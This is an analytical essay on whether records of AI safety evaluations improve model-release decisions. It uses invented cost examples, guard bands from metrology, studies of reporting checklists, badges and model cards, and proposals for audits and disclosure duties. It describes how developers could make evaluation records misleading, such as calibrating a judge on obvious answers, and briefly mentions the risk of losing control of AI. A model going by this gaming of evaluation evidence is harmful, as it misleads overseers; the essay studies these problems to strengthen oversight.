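Now suppose developers use two kinds of test. Both pass 95% of safe models, but a good test passes 5% of dangerous ones, while a weak test passes 60%. Out of 1,000 models, 900 are safe, and either kind of test passes 855 of them. A good test also passes 5 of the 100 dangerous models, so a model that passes has a 5 in 860 chance of being dangerous, or 0.6%. A weak test passes 60 of the dangerous models, which makes the chance 60 in 915, or 6.6%. The official should release a model that passes a good test but hold one that passes a weak test.

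If half of all tests are weak and the official cannot tell which, a model that passes has a 3.7% chance of being dangerous. That is below 4.8%, so the official releases every model that passes.

| What the official knows | Chance of danger after a pass | Best choice after a pass | Average cost per model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test is good | 0.6% | Release | 1.45 |
| The test is weak | 6.6% | Hold | 9.00 |
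| Half of tests are weak, but not which | 3.7% | Release | 6.95 |

With true labels, half of the models cost 1.45 units and half cost 9.00, for an average of about 5.2. True labels therefore save about 1.7 units per model tested. The saving comes entirely from holding the models that passed a weak test.

The label's value depends on the loss from releasing a dangerous model. If that loss is only 100 units, the official should hold a model only when the chance of danger exceeds 9.1%. A pass on either test puts the chance below that, so the label doesn't change the decision. The label is also useless if the loss exceeds about 1,700 units, because even the 0.6% chance of danger that remains after a pass on a good test is too high. Between about 140 and 1,700 units the label has some value, and it is most useful at about 260, where an official without labels would find it hardest to choose between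 releasing and holding the model.

The upper end of that range matters for catastrophic risks. If the possible harm is large enough, no record of an ordinary test can justify a release, so the developer needs a much better test or stronger safeguards.

These numbers are invented, and real officials do not know how many models are dangerous or how often a test misses them. They also have more than two options. An official who learns that a test was weak might order another one instead of holding the model indefinitely. But the example still establishes the premise, which is only that quality sometimes changes the best choice.

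### Guard bands

Engineers have a simpler way to take a measurement's quality into account when they check a product against a limit, which they call conformity assessment. JCGM's guide to the subject, JCGM 106 (2012), distinguishes the tolerance limit, which the true value has to meet, from the acceptance limit, which the measured value has to meet. The gap between them is a guard band:

acceptance limit = tolerance limit − guard band

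The hypothetical developer used no guard band. If it had required the whole 95% interval to lie below 5%, it could have accepted at most 15 flags in 500. The acceptance limit would then have been 3%, giving a guard band of two percentage points.

A guard band lowers the chance of accepting something that breaks the limit, which JCGM calls "consumer's risk", but raises the chance of rejecting something that meets it, which JCGM calls "producer's risk". A model with a true rate of 6% has about a 15% chance of passing under the developer's rule, but well under 1% with the guard band. A model with a true rate of 3% should pass, but the guard band raises its chance of failing from about 1% to about 43%.

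A larger test reduces both risks. With 2,000 requests, a model could pass with up to 80 answers flagged by the judge, or 4%, and a model with a true rate of 3% would fail less than 1% of the time. Unlike the bare 5% rule, a guard band therefore gives developers a reason to test more thoroughly.

A regulator could also put the guard band on the other side of the limit and object to a release only if the whole interval lay above 5%, which would take at least 35 flags. Any result from 16 to 34 flags would then pass or fail depending on which side the regulator chose. The 95% confidence level is only a convention, and a limit on help with weapons should probably have a wider guard band than a limit on help with fraud.

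Setting a guard band requires knowing the uncertainty, including the part that comes from the judge's errors, which is a good practical reason to record it.

### Who is free to act on a record

Buyers sometimes give up the right to test a product. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that was about to license an AI product when it found a clause forbidding any "test or review" of it. The school had the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. A US federal agency would have had a stronger position, because the Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to test high-impact AI systems before using them, monitor them afterwards and ensure that contracts don't prevent this testing and monitoring. These requirements apply to an agency's own use of AI, not to a developer's decision to release a model.

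Officials who have a say over releases may not explain how they use the evidence. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the US government has a framework for evaluating which frontier models companies can release, but has kept most of it secret. If so, outsiders cannot tell whether the quality of a developer's tests affects the government's decisions.

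Developers don't often show publicly that a particular finding changed what they did. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, collected 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The researchers judged that 179 of the findings met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding.

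Governments did little better. The researchers documented some policy response to 40 of 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

A company that quietly fixed a problem would count as not having responded, so the true share of ignored findings is probably below 86%. The study also didn't compare well-documented findings with poorly documented ones, and better records might have prompted more responses. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that decision-makers will act on a record just because it exists.

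### When records are wrong

A data availability statement in a scientific article is a simple kind of record, and researchers have checked how often such statements are true. Rowhani-Farid and Barnett (2016), in *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?*, examined a random sample of the journal's articles. Fifty included a statement that their data were available, 12 of them in public sources. The researchers obtained only one of the 12 public data sets and, by emailing the authors, six of the other 38.

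Checklists can be inaccurate too. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* looked at 250 animal studies from 2018. Eighteen claimed to follow ARRIVE, a set of guidelines for reporting animal experiments, and none came close to full compliance. Only three articles came with a completed checklist, and the entries did not always match the article. Some authors had marked the animals' health and welfare as "not relevant".

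False records can lead to worse decisions than no records. Suppose 80% of the tests in the release example are weak, instead of half. A model that passes an unlabelled test then has a 5.4% chance of being dangerous, so the official holds every model, at an average loss of 9 units. True labels would reduce the loss to about 7.5 units, because the official could release the models that passed a good test. But if every developer with a weak test calls it good and the official believes them, the loss rises to more than 10 units.

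### Reporting rules in medicine and biology

Medical journals have used reporting checklists since the 1990s. Researchers have mostly measured whether the checklists make articles more complete, which doesn't show whether readers make better decisions.

The best-known checklist is CONSORT, for reports of randomised trials. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Articles in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 measures than those in other journals, and five of the differences were significant at the 1% level. For example, articles in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe adequately how the researchers concealed the next patient's group from the staff enrolling patients.

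None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment, so journals that endorse CONSORT may already have been more careful. Endorsement was also a weak measure, since a journal could qualify just by recommending the checklist in its instructions to authors. Three members of the review team disclose that they lead the CONSORT group.

A randomised trial of the ARRIVE checklist gave a much less encouraging result. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, studied 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE. The journal's staff asked the authors of a random half to complete the checklist and give the page where the manuscript covered each item. Trained assessors who did not know which manuscripts were in which group then scored the accepted ones, 340 without the request and 332 with it. (The abstract gives a total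 of 762, but the two groups add up to 672.)

No manuscript in either group met the whole checklist. Of its 38 items, only the reporting of animal husbandry details improved, from 52.1% to 74.1% of manuscripts. Hair and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a rise from 30% to 50% on a single item, so it could have missed smaller improvements. Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

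Nature's journals seem to have achieved more. From May 2013 they required authors in the life sciences to complete a checklist while revising their articles. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) examined whether articles on animal experiments reported randomisation, blinding, how the researchers chose the sample size, and which animals they excluded. Before the change, none of 203 articles reported all the relevant items. Afterwards 31 of 181 did, or about 17%. In matched articles from other journals, the numbers were 1 of 164 before and 1 of 189 after.

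This study was observational and its assessors often disagreed, but the comparison with other journals makes a general trend in science an unlikely explanation. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* compared Nature with Cell and also linked the checklist to better reporting on some items, but found no clear change in how often articles reported the animals' sex.

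The timing and length of the checklists may explain part of the difference between Nature and PLOS ONE. Nature's authors had to complete the checklist during revision, when they were close to publication and had good reason to satisfy the editors. Nature's checklist was also much shorter, with about ten items. Because only the PLOS ONE study was randomised, neither explanation is certain.

Announcing a rule seems to do little by itself. *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd* found that journals' support for ARRIVE did not improve reporting in papers on animal welfare, pain relief and anaesthesia. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite Journal awareness* audited 580 papers from the Journal of Neurophysiology after its publisher had tightened the instructions to authors, and found that 23% of them reported a measure of variability without defining it.

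Even good compliance would not prove that the research had improved. Under the Nature study's rules, an article that stated "we did not randomise the animals" met the requirement. Likewise, "no outside test" is a complete entry in the record for the 4%. Such an entry is useful only if it leads readers to trust the number less.

### Badges for open data

Some journals reward openness by printing a badge on the article. Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues (2016), in *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices*, studied Psychological Science, which introduced badges in 2014. According to *What incentives increase data sharing in health and medical research?*, the share of the journal's articles reporting open data rose from 1.5% in early 2012 to 39.4% in early 2015. The journal did not assign badges at random, so other changes in psychology might account for some of the rise.

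*Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?* (Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett, 2020) reports a randomised trial. The researchers offered some authors a badge for sharing their data and only told the others about data sharing. Two of the 57 articles in the badge group shared their data, compared with two of the 54 in the other group. The odds ratio was 0.9, with an interval from 0.1 to 9.0.

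Such a small trial could easily have missed a modest effect. The top of the interval corresponds to roughly 26% of authors sharing their data, so the trial does seem to rule out a rise to 39% at BMJ Open. Medical researchers may respond less to badges than psychologists do because patients' data are harder to share. Rowhani-Farid and colleagues also cite a study of the journal Biostatistics, where badges were associated with only a 7.6% increase in data sharing and no change in code sharing.

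This suggests that a "verified" mark or a "Confidentially Reviewed" label alone may not give AI developers much incentive. A developer stands to gain much more from releasing a model than a scientist gains from a badge.

### Studies of AI documentation

The most widely used record in AI is the model card, proposed in 2019, which summarises a model's intended uses, performance and limitations. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% on evaluation.

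Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards affect how often models are downloaded. One of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, which took about 40 minutes per card. They compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models, and found a moderate increase for the models with new cards. This shows that documentation can affect behaviour, but not that it leads to safer choices, since an honest account of a model's limitations should sometimes reduce its downloads.

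In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) came closer to studying decisions. Their software uses a language model to write a report on an AI model's risks, drawing on similar models' cards and on real incidents. In the main experiment, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two AI models for media industry tasks, using either ordinary model cards or these reports. With the reports, participants gave better reasons for their choices and decided more cautiously.

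More caution is not always better, though, because holding a safe model has drawbacks too. Rao and colleagues compared the software's output with developers' cards. At the setting they judged the best balance, about 20% of the risks it retrieved matched a risk on the card. Many of the others were probably real risks that the developers had left out, but if some were not, the reports could have made people cautious for the wrong reasons. The reports also described the models' risks, not the quality of the tests, so the experiment does not directly support records like the one for the 4%.

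There is less evidence on whether such records improve readers' understanding. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Crisan and colleagues in which interactive model cards helped users understand how a model behaves. For *Evaluation Cards*, the only evidence is favourable comments from interviews, such as one policy participant's remark that "it's huge" how much time the cards save. The team plans a systematic usability study.

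No study appears to have measured whether better records change decisions to release frontier models, let alone improve them. There also seems to be no experiment with regulators.

Researchers could fairly easily run an experiment to test whether records improve decisions. They could describe models they know to be safe or dangerous, because they planted the faults themselves, and ask officials and safety staff whether to release or hold each one. A random half of the participants would get the full record, and the other half would get only the headline number. If records raised the share of correct decisions from 60% to 75%, about 150 independent decisions in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment would test the first three premises, but not whether real officials have the power to act or whether real records are true.

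### Costs, gaming and conflicts of interest

For frontier models, the cost of a record is probably not the main obstacle. If one unit in the release example stands for $1 million, a true label is worth about $1.7 million per model. Calibrating the judge on 1,100 answers with three raters takes 3,300 labels, which would cost $330,000 even at $100 each. If the official understood the record only half the time and could act on it in only half of those cases, the record would still be worth about $430,000. A small research group testing an old model would get much less for its money.

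The developer pays for the record, but most of the benefit goes to the public. A developer that truthfully describes a weak test may even be worse off, because the official would then hold back its model. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists conflicts of interest among the main problems when companies assess their own models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal.

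This conflict can lead developers to report selectively without lying. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites interviews in which developers were selective about the ethical issues they documented. Puhlfürß (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, found that developers emphasise their models' capabilities and reliability and tend to overlook matters such as fairness. Rao and colleagues found that only 14% of 450,000 model cards mentioned risks, and that 96% of those copied text from other cards.

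Developers can also make a true record misleading. For example, a developer could calibrate its judge on obvious answers and truthfully report a specificity of 0.99 that would not hold for subtler ones. *Novelty, Consistency, Transparency* similarly warns that if journals keep demanding novel and perfectly consistent results, psychology researchers may adopt open practices strategically, to make their articles look transparent.

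### Outside checks and legal duties

One remedy is for outsiders to fill in the record. In the Evaluation Cards database, they report more of the basic settings than developers do, although still very few. But they may also have conflicts of interest. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators also often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

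The LessWrong post *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* predicts that most of the facts in a risk analysis will have to come from the company anyway. This seems right for the 4%, because only the developer knows how many cutoffs its staff tried, and it holds the logs that would prove that number.

It may therefore be more practical for the developer to complete the record and someone else to audit it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes audits in which third parties use secure access to non-public information to evaluate developers' practices and verify their safety claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that such audits are premature because companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She is concerned with the risk of losing control of AI, which researchers have no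 settled way to measure.

Records could at least supply claims about the instruments that an auditor can check. If a developer states that its judge has a specificity of 0.98, an auditor could run the judge on 100 answers chosen at random from those that human raters call harmless, and should find about two false flags. If the specificity were really 0.90, there would be about ten, and the auditor would see two or fewer only about once in 500 audits. This check would take a few hours and would catch a serious exaggeration. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers could arise while a company is still using the model internally, and an audit shortly before release would come too late for those.

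Auditors do not need to check every record if the penalties are high enough. If releasing a model is worth 10 units to a developer and auditors check one record in five, the penalty for a false record must exceed 50 units for the developer to expect a loss from lying. The penalty would need to be larger in practice because audits do not always detect false records.

A legal duty to disclose would also change how officials treat a blank entry. While disclosure is voluntary, an official in the original example releases every model that passes an unlabelled test, so developers with weak tests do best to leave the entry blank. If the law required officials to treat a blank entry as a weak test, they would hold back models with blank entries. Developers with good tests would then have a strong reason to fill in the entry, and developers with weak tests would have a reason to improve them.

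Requiring developers to complete a long form could easily produce the box-ticking seen with ARRIVE. The results from the Nature journals suggest asking for a few important items while the developer still needs approval. A regulator could start by requiring the dated test plan, the interval, and the four counts used to calculate the judge's accuracy before release. It could also have an auditor relabel a sample of the answers.
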